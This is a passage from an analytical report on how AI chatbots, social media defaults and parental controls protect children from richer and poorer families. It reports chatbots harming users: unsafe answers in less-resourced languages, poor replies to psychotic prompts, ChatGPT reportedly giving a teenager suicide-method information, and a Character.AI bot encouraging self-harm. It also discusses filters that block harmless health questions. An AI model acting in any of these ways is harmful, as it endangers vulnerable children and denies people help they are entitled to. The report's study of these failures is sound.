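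Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages. English makes up a quarter of the combined score, so the other three languages must average about 0.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, was slightly less safe than Flash in English (0.63) but averaged about 0.59 in the other languages. A parent who tried both models in English would have had no reason to think Pro was safer for a child who writes in another language.

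The gap can be even wider for languages with less text online. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, received the same harmful requests in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). Software labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the answers in Yoruba.

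These tests mostly cover people who ask for something dangerous. They don't cover children who need help, which is harder to test because people express distress differently in different languages. *EMPATH* (2026) notes that both the phrases people use and the crisis services available differ between English and Mexican Spanish. A chatbot that translates perfectly could still miss an indirect plea for help, or give a Mexican teenager an American hotline. *DistressBench* (2026), another test of crisis support, is only in English and follows American norms. So we know least about how well chatbots protect children whose parents may also be unable to read an English alert.

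### Is the free version less safe?

Families who can't afford a subscription may get a weaker model. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. They wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or hallucinations, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions did badly on the psychotic messages, and the free version did worse than the newer paid one, GPT-5.

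Press reports of the results are easy to misread. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives an odds ratio of almost 26 for the free version and about 8 for GPT-5. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 and 9. Each ratio compares a version's replies to psychotic messages with its replies to ordinary ones, so the ratios do not mean that the free version was 26 or 43 times worse than the paid one.

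Suppose, for illustration, that each version gives a poor reply to 5% of ordinary messages, which is odds of 1 to 19. The free version's odds ratio of 26 would raise the odds to 26 to 19, or 58% poor replies, and the paid version's ratio of 8 would raise them to 8 to 19, or 30%. The other pair of figures gives 69% and 32%. Either way, the free version would give poor replies about twice as often as the paid one.

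That would still be a serious difference, but it is less certain than the headlines suggest. According to JAMA Network, which published the study, the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. The researchers sent each message only once, and at least two newer versions had come out by publication. The same team has since tested Gemini, and Columbia Magazine reports that the free versions failed most often in those tests too.

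The researchers point out that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, so those who most need a safe reply may be the least able to pay for one. But most richer users don't pay either. One of the researchers told Dolan that ChatGPT had 900 million users and only 50 million subscribers. Even if every subscriber belonged to the richest fifth of users, nearly three-quarters of that fifth would still use the free version. A weak free version is therefore mainly a problem for users at all income levels, though subscribers are probably richer than average.

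### Who can check the answers?

ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This safeguard depends on adults supervising their own use, and checking takes time and knowledge. A mother who asks about her son's medicine can check the answer with a friend who is a nurse, if she has one. If she doesn't, she can search online, where she may find an AI summary with the same mistake.

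Poole-Dayan and colleagues worried that the people who got the worst answers would also be the least able to spot the errors. Their study didn't measure how well anyone checked the answers, but the worry is reasonable because a user has to know something about a subject to notice when an answer is wrong.

Answers from paid chatbots may be easier to check. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* compares answers about a rare autoimmune disease. The paid chatbots had a median score of 42 for the quality of their treatment information, and the free ones 33. On a measure of transparency and references to outside sources, the medians were 27 and 11, so users of the free chatbots had less to check the answers against. The paid and free groups contained different products, including a paid search tool, so price may not explain the whole difference. Both groups wrote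 at a level suited to readers with more than a four-year university degree, so paying didn't make the answers any easier to read for a parent who left school at 16.

Children may not realise that they need to check what AI tells them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 35% knew that it can't. In each of the three income groups, 51% had heard from their school how to judge whether AI information is accurate. This even split is more encouraging than the gap in AI training between richer and poorer school districts, although children who remember the lesson may not be able to apply it.

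### When attentive parents didn't know

The two best-known deaths linked to chatbots suggest that the danger extends to families with knowledgeable, attentive parents. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, had noticed that he was withdrawing, taken him to a therapist and restricted his phone. She has said that when she asked whom he was texting, he told her it was an AI bot, and she was relieved that it wasn't a person.

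Garcia was supervising her son and knew he was talking to a bot, but she didn't know that a bot could carry on an intimate relationship with a child. Few parents at any income level knew that in 2023. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI that August, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, later confided in it about suicide and received information about methods. His mother, a therapist, and his father found the conversations only when they looked through his phone after he died. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

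Neither company offered parental controls when these boys died, so we can't tell from their cases whether an alert would have saved them. But the cases show that even a parent who has professional knowledge and is closely involved in a child's life may not know what a chatbot is saying to the child. Parents have little reason to worry about a chatbot that helps with homework, and a teenager can keep using the same app to talk about other things.

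We can't infer from two cases how common such deaths are, or which families suffer them most often. For instance, a father who couldn't unlock his son's phone wouldn't know he had a case to bring.

### What would show who is harmed?

According to *AI in Psychotherapy*, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. The figures are not broken down by income. Even if they were, they would not show how much harm the chatbot caused, because many of these people were in distress before they opened the app, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

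To find out whether poorer children suffer more harm, researchers would need to follow the same children over time, starting before they use a chatbot heavily. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether using the chatbot made children unhappy or whether children who were already unhappy used it more. They would need to know which products each child used, the age listed on each account and which safeguards were on. They would need to record language and parents' working hours as well as income.

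A study should measure outcomes without relying on parents' accounts, because parents who are at home less may notice less. It could use hospital records for self-harm and exams taken without AI for learning. It would also have to include children who use chatbots and come to no harm, whom lawsuits and news reports leave out.

Serious harm is rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose that in a year it happens to 2 in 1,000 poorer children and 1 in 1,000 richer ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 children in each group, or 47,000 in all. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204. A survey that size would include one or two cases on average, and could easily include none even though the risk for poorer children was twice as high.

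Health records could provide the numbers, but they don't usually include chatbot use. Shen and colleagues want clinicians to ask patients about it routinely. If hospitals recorded the answers for children who arrive after harming themselves, researchers could at least compare chatbot use among richer and poorer patients. Researchers would still need the same information about children who never go to hospital to estimate the risk.

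## Do protective defaults help families who never change the settings?

Protective defaults reach far more families than controls a parent has to find, and in several studies they helped people with less money or knowledge the most. Much of the evidence comes from studies of pensions, medicine bottles and apartment windows. Less comes from social media, and no study seems to have compared how defaults on AI products work for richer and poorer households.

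### Why people leave settings alone

People keep default settings partly out of inertia, because changing a setting means making a decision, and people put decisions off. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes three other reasons: people take a default as advice from whoever chose it, keeping it is easier than changing it, and they dislike giving up something they already have.

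Suppose a mother finds that her son's new account is private. She may assume the company had a good reason for the setting. To make the account public, she would have to find the right menu, and she might feel she was taking a protection away from him. If the account had started as public, similar considerations would have discouraged her from making it private.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting out with opting in. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. But the effect varied a great deal. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default.

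Defaults worked better when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. A teenager who thinks a filter exists to protect a company from legal trouble may therefore be more likely to turn it off than one who thinks it is good advice.

### What pensions show about a default's quality

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Employees could still leave the plan or change how much they paid in. Among new employees with similar lengths of service, participation rose from 37% to 86%.

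Participation rose most among the lowest paid. It went from 13% to 80% for employees earning under $20,000, and from roughly two-thirds to over 90% for those earning $80,000 or more. The gap between the two groups shrank from more than 50 percentage points to less than 20, and no one had to teach the lowest paid about pensions.

But the company had set the default contribution at only 3% of pay, and about three-quarters of the new participants stayed at that rate. Because the company added 50 cents for each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay, many of them missed out on matching money. Some would probably have chosen a higher rate if they had needed to sign up themselves. In the Oakfield and Riverside example, the weak default had the same drawback for Oakfield.

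The long-term benefit was also smaller than the rise in participation suggests. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Employees who weren't enrolled automatically often began saving later, and people who left a company withdrew 42% of their balances on average.

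The first problem may matter less for children's safety. Few parents on Snapchat or Instagram ever caught up by linking accounts, so a default there could keep more of its advantage. The second has a closer parallel, because every new phone or account gives a child another chance to enter an adult's birth date. Choi and colleagues suggest tying saving rates to a trait such as the worker's age, so that the rates don't reset with each new job. A child's protections could similarly carry over from one account to the next if the company knew that both belonged to the same child.

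### Who gains most from a good default?

*Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) tested this question directly. A nudge, such as a default, changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. In the first experiment, 825 Americans answered five questions about money, such as which credit card would cost least. For each question, the researchers randomly preselected the best answer, a worse answer or nothing.

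People chose the best answer 71% of the time when nothing was preselected. A good default raised this to 78%, and a bad one lowered it to 62%. Defaults affected the half of participants with lower socioeconomic status (a measure combining income, education and occupation) more than twice as much as the other half. Good defaults therefore narrowed the gap between the two halves, and bad ones widened it.

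Participants didn't expect this. They predicted that they would do about equally well with a good default (65%) and a bad one (64%). Parents may likewise underestimate how much a preselected setting affects what they end up with.

Knowledge seems to explain most of the difference by status. Once Mrkva and colleagues accounted for financial literacy and skill with numbers, status no longer clearly mattered. In their fifth experiment, status made no difference, but defaults had more than five times as much effect on people with below-average financial literacy as on the others. A well-paid father who finds settings menus confusing may therefore gain more from a default than a poorer father who repairs phones.

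The pattern also appeared outside finance. In April 2020, Mrkva and colleagues asked 305 people about precautions against COVID-19. Preselecting the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, and the effect was over four times larger for people of below-average status.

Most of these were choices on a survey screen, with no more than a couple of dollars at stake. The researchers also studied 753 people whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension, and those of lower status were more likely to say they had kept the default. That is real behaviour, but keeping the default may not have helped them, since many default pension rates are too low.

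Mrkva and colleagues cite an opposing theory that poorer people are "nudge-proof" because their circumstances leave them little freedom to change what they do. That may be true of a default that costs money to keep, but it seems less likely for a content filter, which is free.

The finding about bad defaults matters as much for AI products as the one about good defaults. ChatGPT uses teenagers' conversations for training unless someone opts out. If families with less technical knowledge are more likely to leave that setting on, more of their children's conversations will end up in training data.

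### How much of the effect is real?

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so an average of published results can be too high. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) adjusted the same data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04.

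They also divided nudges into three types. Defaults are "structure" nudges, which change how options are arranged. The table converts the estimates into percentages, assuming that half of people would choose the safer setting without a nudge.

| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations | Share choosing the safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | – | 50% |
| All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 | 71% |
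| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 | 52% |
| Structure nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 | 77% |
| Structure nudges, corrected | 0.12 (range 0 to 0.43) | 56% (range 50% to 71%) |
| Defaults only, uncorrected | 0.68 | 81% |

*Sources: Maier and colleagues; Jachimowicz and colleagues for defaults only. The percentages are conversions.*

Maier and colleagues called the evidence on structure nudges undecided. They found strong evidence that nudges that give people information have no effect on average, which is a bad sign for safeguards that rely on warnings and reminders. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion about attempts to change behaviour without rewards.

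But some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumed the true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve were centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges would backfire, yet 91% of the published results were positive. The correction assumes the missing negative results went unpublished, but they may never have existed if most nudges have very little effect and a few have a large one.

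Replication Index's own estimate is 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. That figure leaves out negative results, so it is too optimistic a forecast for a company about to try something new.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated the results for defaults, although they used an older method that works poorly when results vary this much. The strongest reason to trust defaults is that ordinary company records show large effects, as well as small experiments. In Madrian and Shea's study, participation rose by 49 percentage points, and publication bias can't explain a change that large among thousands of employees. Publication bias could still make us overestimate the effect of a typical default.

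### Medicine bottles and windows

Child-resistant packaging is a default that most parents never think about. A 1970 US law led to rules requiring it for about 30 categories of medicines and household products. Prescription bottles come with a child-resistant cap unless someone asks the pharmacist for an ordinary one.

Deaths of under-fives from these products fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities*. The packaging can't explain all of this nearly 90% fall, since emergency treatment also improved and some dangerous products became less common. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a research review, cites a fall of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among under-fives after the packaging was introduced. The Commission's staff credit the packaging rules with saving more than 900 children,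 according to *Chasing red herrings*, a study of how children open medicine bottles.

The law requires bottles to be significantly difficult, but not impossible, for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults. The packaging mainly delays a child until an adult notices, so it works better when someone is nearby and has closed the cap properly.

More than half of child poisonings involve products in packaging that meets the rules. The packaging could still be working, because most dangerous medicines now come in it. Suppose 90% of the products in homes have safer caps and account for 55% of poisonings. The other 10% would account for 45%, so a product without a safer cap would be about seven times as likely to poison a child.

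None of these figures shows whether poorer children gained more. New York's window guards are better evidence, because the city aimed them at poor neighbourhoods. In the early 1970s, young children in the city were falling to their deaths from apartment windows, so its health department began a programme called Children Can't Fly. Staff visited families, ran a publicity campaign and gave free guards to those with young children in the areas with the most falls. Spiegel and Lindaman's *Children Can't Fly* (1977) reports that falls in the Bronx dropped by half between 1973 and 1975.

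The programme had no comparison group and did several things at once, so its results may not be due to the window guards alone. But it worked far better than London's free smoke alarms. Unlike a smoke alarm, a window guard has no battery to replace and doesn't go off when someone is cooking, so a family has little reason to remove it.

In 1976, the city went further and made landlords responsible for guards in apartments where young children lived. Tenants no longer had to buy or install them. If her landlord obeyed the law, a mother who worked nights got the same guards as one who was home all day.

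### Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which turn on several protections by default. The accounts are private, only people the teenager follows or is already connected to can message them, and the app hides more sensitive content. It also mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and reminds teenagers to leave after an hour of use each day. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

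In April 2025, Meta announced that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in Teen Accounts had kept the protections on. At the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision. This is the clearest sign from social media that defaults can reach families that opt-in controls miss.

Still, the 97% partly reflects the need for permission, because a 14-year-old who would like a public account may not want to ask for one. It also leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, who could change most of the settings themselves, and children who gave an adult's age. If a fifth of 13- to 15-year-olds had given an adult's age, the protections would cover about 78% of that age group.

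Even when a teen stays in a Teen Account, its protections may not work. In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, published a test of Instagram's safety tools with university researchers and child-safety groups. They judged 30 of the 47 tools they tested (64%) ineffective or no longer available. Nine worked with limitations, and eight (17%) worked as described. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the test, Instagram showed the teen test accounts posts about self-harm, highly sexualised material and misogynistic comments.

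Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. The company said teenagers placed in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

Both could be right, because a filter can halve the number of posts about self-harm and still let some through to a tester who looks for them. Béjar's group also counted every tool equally, so a rarely used comment filter mattered as much as private accounts. Béjar had already testified against Meta, and several of the groups campaign for stricter rules, but Meta hasn't released the data that outsiders would need to check its reply. If the company is right about the average teenager, it could show this by publishing data on what teenagers saw before and after the change, including those whose parents never opened the app.

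A company can also use a default to spread a riskier feature. In May 2026, Meta launched Instants, a feature for sending photos that disappear after one viewing. According to Love146 (2026), a charity that works against child trafficking, Meta turned Instants on for existing teen accounts, and a teenager or parent had to find the setting to turn it off. Child-safety groups published instructions within a day. Parents who follow such groups could use the instructions right away, but Instants stayed on for families who never change the settings.

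### Regulators and phone makers change the defaults

Under Britain's Children's Code, which took full effect in September 2021, online services that children are likely to use should set privacy high by default. Around that time, several large companies changed their default settings for young users. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private. YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s and made their uploads private, and TikTok stopped sending younger teenagers notifications late in the evening.

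Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, examined its effects in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). He counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of these in 2021, more than in any other year.

The timing suggests that the code mattered, although American politicians were also pressuring the companies that year. Many of the changes applied worldwide, so children in countries without such a code benefited too. But a count of announcements doesn't show how many children were safer afterwards, or how many of them came from poorer homes.

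A default on the device can cover many apps at once. In June 2026, Apple previewed new protections for iOS 27, the iPhone software due that autumn. According to Love146, parents have to set daily time limits themselves, but the protections in the table are on from the start.

| Apple protection, on by default | Who is covered | What a parent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring of nudity and graphic images in Messages and FaceTime | Under-18s | Nothing |
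| Ask to Browse | Under-13s | Approve each website the child hasn't visited before |
| Ask to Buy | Under-13s | Approve each app download or in-app purchase |
| Approval of new contacts in Phone, Messages and FaceTime | Under-13s | Approve each new person |

*Source: Love146.*

The blurring works without a parent. The three approval features also start with safe settings, but they require a parent to review requests. If a ten-year-old opens five new websites a day, Ask to Browse alone would produce about 150 requests a month. A father who can't look at his phone at work has to either leave his son without a page he needs for homework or approve everything on his break without checking it. He may eventually turn the feature off.

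So a family with little time may get strict protection for a few weeks and then much less. The blurring doesn't require such effort from families, so Apple could test this by comparing how long they keep each feature.

These protections also depend on the phone's account identifying the user as a child. A parent who passes on an old iPhone without changing the account leaves the child with an adult's settings.

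### A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers

The best evidence on how a chatbot's design affects children comes from a trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils, mostly aged 14 to 17, took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the year's curriculum.

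In each session, a teacher first went over a topic. The pupils then practised problems with whatever help their class had been given, and finally took an exam on the same topic with no help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice:

- their textbook and notes only
- an ordinary chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4
- a tutor that ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer

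For the tutor, teachers had also supplied the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that pupils commonly made.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook classes | Exam score, compared with textbook classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

*Source: Bastani and colleagues.*

These percentages are relative to the textbook classes' scores. If those classes had averaged 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, the ordinary chatbot would have raised practice scores to 44 and lowered exam scores to 25. The tutor would have raised practice scores to 68 and left exam scores at about 30.

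Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they got through more problems but did less of the thinking. Pupils with the tutor had to work out more for themselves, which largely avoided the loss.

A limit inside the chatbot doesn't depend on anyone noticing this harm, which supervision at home could easily miss. A mother who checked her daughter's practice problems would have seen much better work than before, and the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

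Although the tutor greatly raised practice scores, it didn't improve exam scores. Pupils with a textbook and a good teacher did just as well on the exam. The trial supports giving hints rather than answers, but it doesn't show that children without an AI tutor are falling behind.

The trial also covered only one school, and the exams came straight after practice, so it can't show what a year of chatbot use would do. It used GPT-4, which is more than three years old. The ordinary chatbot got these problems right only about half the time, while current models would rarely get them wrong. Pupils who copy from a current model would do even better in practice, but a new trial is needed to find out how they would do in the exam. They might lose more because they never had to catch a mistake, or less because the explanations are better.

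The tutor was also stricter than a default, because pupils couldn't switch it to giving answers. In ChatGPT for Teens, a pupil can leave the tutoring mode by deleting one word. That default might help pupils who want to learn and have never looked for the setting, but a pupil who wants the answers will delete the word.

### What nobody has measured about AI defaults

No study seems to have measured how the effect of an AI product's defaults varies with household income. Mrkva and colleagues' experiments suggest that poorer families would be more likely to keep such defaults, but the participants were adults answering questions about their own choices, whereas a parent may want a chatbot filter that the teenager is trying to remove. The Turkish trial measured what children learned but didn't compare pupils from richer and poorer homes.

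A company could fill much of this gap with data it already has. OpenAI, for instance, could compare the share of teenagers in richer and poorer areas who had its stronger content filters on, before and after it stopped requiring a linked parent for those filters. If the share was higher in richer areas before the change and equal afterward, the default would have removed a difference in protection between the areas.

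That comparison would still miss teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults. To include them, researchers would need to ask a sample of families which accounts their children use and check each account's settings. They could ask about income and working hours at the same time.

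## What do defaults cost, and what can parents do better?

Strict defaults apply even to families who never open a settings menu, but some of their drawbacks affect those same families most. A child without a tutor loses more when a chatbot won't help, and an adult without an identity card may fail an age check. Parents also know things about their child that no company does. Several designs try to combine safe defaults with a parent's judgement, though most work badly on a phone that the whole family shares.

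### One setting for every family

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that parents are often better placed than lawmakers to decide what suits a child. Parents know how mature the child is, how often an adult is around and what the child wants the chatbot for. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a paper for the conservative America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case. One parent may want a chatbot only as a maths tutor, while another may be comfortable with questions about sex education and want to be notified only about self-harm. Burtell and Thayer suggest letting parents type the limits they want into a text box.

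But a product without strict defaults also starts every family on the same setting. If that setting is loose, every worried parent has to find the menu and change it, whereas a strict one leaves that task only to parents who want something looser. The objection is also weaker for settings on which parents mostly agree. Parents disagree about bedtimes, but hardly any want a chatbot to help a child hide suicidal thoughts.

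Loosening a default can reduce a teenager's privacy. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new limits for teenagers in a settlement with most US states, which still needed a judge's approval. Under-18s will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, not counting long videos, and won't be able to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. except for messaging. Only a parent can relax these limits, and according to EFF (2026), the teenager first has to link accounts with the parent. The parent then sees the usernames of the teenager's connections and of the people who message them.

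EFF points out that some teenagers work during the permitted hours to support their families. Suppose a 17-year-old gets home from a restaurant job at half past eleven. His mother may be happy for him to scroll until one, but she can't allow it without also being shown a list of his friends. Meta could fix this by letting parents change a time limit without seeing anything else.

Josh Golin of Fairplay said he was disappointed that the deal doesn't, by default, turn off the recommendation algorithms that lead children to predators and harmful content (Ortutay, 2026, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*). A strict limit on hours can therefore inconvenience some families and still leave the most dangerous feature on.

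### What a ban takes away

ITIF opposes banning chatbots for minors partly because chatbots are available at any hour, including when no friend or trusted adult is. It says a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. Poorer children would lose more from a rule against talking to AI about feelings, because they are more likely than richer children to have these conversations and their parents would find it harder to pay for a replacement.

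Bans also end harmless uses. The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) describes creative and playful experiments that stopped along with the risky ones when Character.AI shut out under-18s. Suddenly losing a chatbot may also be dangerous. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley asked the state before the ban took effect to issue a public warning that some children might harm themselves. Character.AI phased the ban in slowly.

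These are good arguments against bans, but weaker ones against defaults that change how a chatbot answers. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the hint-giving tutor could still get help and lost only the option of having it do the work. Mock and colleagues' safety instruction made chatbots fail simulated teenagers less often without ending the conversations. A child with no counsellor needs such protections more, because there may be nobody else to correct a bad answer. Nobody yet knows whether children who confide in chatbots end up better or worse off, so a ban on emotional conversations might remove a source of help, a danger or both.

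ITIF similarly warns that if lawmakers banned targeted advertising to children, companies would offer fewer free services, and that lower-income households would suffer most. It doesn't estimate how many services would close or start charging. Companies could also still show advertisements that don't use a child's data.

### Filters that block health information

A filter meant for pornography can also block advice about the body. EFF reports that Meta has used its restricted-goods rule to justify removing information about abortion medication. It also accuses Meta of enforcing its nudity rule inconsistently on posts about breast cancer and self-examination, and more harshly on gay and lesbian content than on straight content. ITIF raises the same problem with chatbots, asking whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as a "sexual conversation".

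Poorer children may run into such mistakes more often, since they are more likely to ask AI about their health or body. Companies can reduce the problem with narrower filters that, for example, block sexual roleplay but let a chatbot explain contraception. Testers can check these filters by counting both the harmless questions the chatbot refuses and the dangerous ones it answers.

Handing the decision to parents may make things worse for some children. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues warn in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) that parental controls can harm LGBTQ+ children looking for support they don't want their parents to know about. Burtell and Thayer want companies to alert parents to words such as "sex", "depressed" and "anxiety". That rule would alert parents when a girl asks about contraception or a boy has anxiety about an exam. A parent who gets ten of these alerts a week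 may stop reading them. Even ITIF, which wants parents to have better controls, objects to making companies collect logs of children's chats, because some parents don't have their child's best interests in mind.

### Who can't prove their age?

Defaults for minors depend on age checks, and some people have no easy way to show their age. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. People on lower incomes are more likely to lack one. Age checks may also burden or misjudge children who share devices, have disabilities or are transgender, according to *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026). *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) notes that face scans can fail for people who can't hold a steady pose or who have facial paralysis, and recommends keeping alternatives such as in-person checks.

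The harm from an age check depends on what happens to people who fail it. If a chatbot gives its teen version to anyone who can't prove they are an adult, a 16-year-old without documents loses nothing, but her mother also gets the teen version if she has no photo ID. If a service shuts out everyone who can't prove they are at least 16, the girl loses access to a service she is entitled to use.

Under Meta's settlement, any commercial age check the company uses must, within a year, mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. EFF found no limit on how many adults it may mistake for children, although those adults can appeal. The error limits also don't count children who cheat, for example by having an older cousin sit for the face scan.

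Research on age checks for children has paid more attention to privacy than to mistakes. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on these checks. Privacy came up in 46 of them, and accuracy, error or fairness in 25. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded a child, or what the child could do about it.

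People are least comfortable with the age checks that require the least from a family. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues describe, two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age, and 38% were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print. Only 16% were comfortable with technology that estimates their age by tracking what they do online. OpenAI's age prediction is this kind of check. If a mother and son share an account, the software has to base its estimate on both people's chats.

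Lueks and colleagues recommend parental controls on the child's own device as the first choice, because they send no identity data to anyone else. They rate these controls as highly reliable "if enabled", but acknowledge that the controls work only where parents are engaged and comfortable with technology. The ranking is sensible for privacy, but it puts the option that requires the most from parents first. Busy families may be better suited to the second choice, in which the phone itself estimates the user's age or reads an identity card, and tells the app only whether the person is old enough.

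### Do blocked children go somewhere worse?

When US states required age checks on pornography sites, some users hid their location with a VPN, and others moved to sites that ignored the law. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, warns that restrictions on chatbots could have the same effect. A child could switch to a foreign service or run a freely available model on a home computer, with few or no safeguards.

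British figures suggest that only a minority of children use technical means to get around age restrictions. In the UK government's research report *Children's circumvention behaviours online*, 7% of children said they used a VPN to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. In a separate Internet Matters survey, the most common trick was simply entering a false date of birth, which 13% of children had done, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report*. The association, whose members sell age checks, says this isn't a failure of real age checks.

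A protective default can lose much of its benefit if even a few children leave for a much more dangerous service. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children would come to harm on an unprotected chatbot, and that a new default drives 7% of the 1,000 to a service three times as risky. If the default prevents 60% of harm among those who stay, 58 children are harmed in total, which is still a large improvement. If it prevents only 20%, 95 are harmed, because the added harm to those who left cancels most of the benefit. These figures are invented and assume that the children who leave are no more vulnerable than the rest.

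Euronews (2026) reports that in the Internet Matters survey, 26% of parents had let their child bypass an age check and 17% had actively helped. One mother helped her 13-year-old son because she knew the game he wanted to play and was happy with it. She may well have been right about the game, but a parent who enters an adult's birth date to get past a check may remove every protection on the child's account when they wanted to change only one. This is a strong argument for letting parents loosen one protection and keep the rest.

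### What parents can notice

In December 2024 a Texas mother sued Character.AI on behalf of her 17-year-old son, known in court as J.F. According to Burtell and Thayer's summary of the case, his parents had banned social media at home and set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but the App Store rated Character.AI 12+, and he downloaded it at 15 without telling them. Within months he had stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to lash out at his parents. They searched his phone and found nothing. They also cut his screen time and asked his therapist for help. They didn't discover until months later that a chatbot had been encouraging him to harm himself.

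The parental controls missed the app, but the boy's parents saw that something was wrong. In Adam Raine's case, according to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody told the family. Parents can see whether a child is eating, sleeping and meeting friends, while the company has a record of the conversation. A timely alert could give parents both kinds of information, which would help if they are able to act on it.

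Parents can also talk with a child about what a chatbot is for. Research that Lueks and colleagues review tends to support conversation over restriction. One study of TikTok suggests that discussion does more than technical restrictions alone to weaken the link between heavy use and harm. Families who talk easily probably differ in other ways too, so the talking may not explain the whole effect.

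Parents don't need technical knowledge to have a useful conversation with their child about AI. Common Sense Media's *Five Tips After Meta's $17B Teen Safety Settlement* advised parents to check their child's account, because new defaults don't always apply to existing users, and to ask what the child uses Meta AI for. Checking the account requires the child's phone and some familiarity with the menus, but a parent can ask the question on the walk to school.

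### What did 24 parents want from a chatbot?

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They recruited 10 with fliers on and around a university campus and 14 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They don't report the parents' incomes. All but one parent had used a chatbot.

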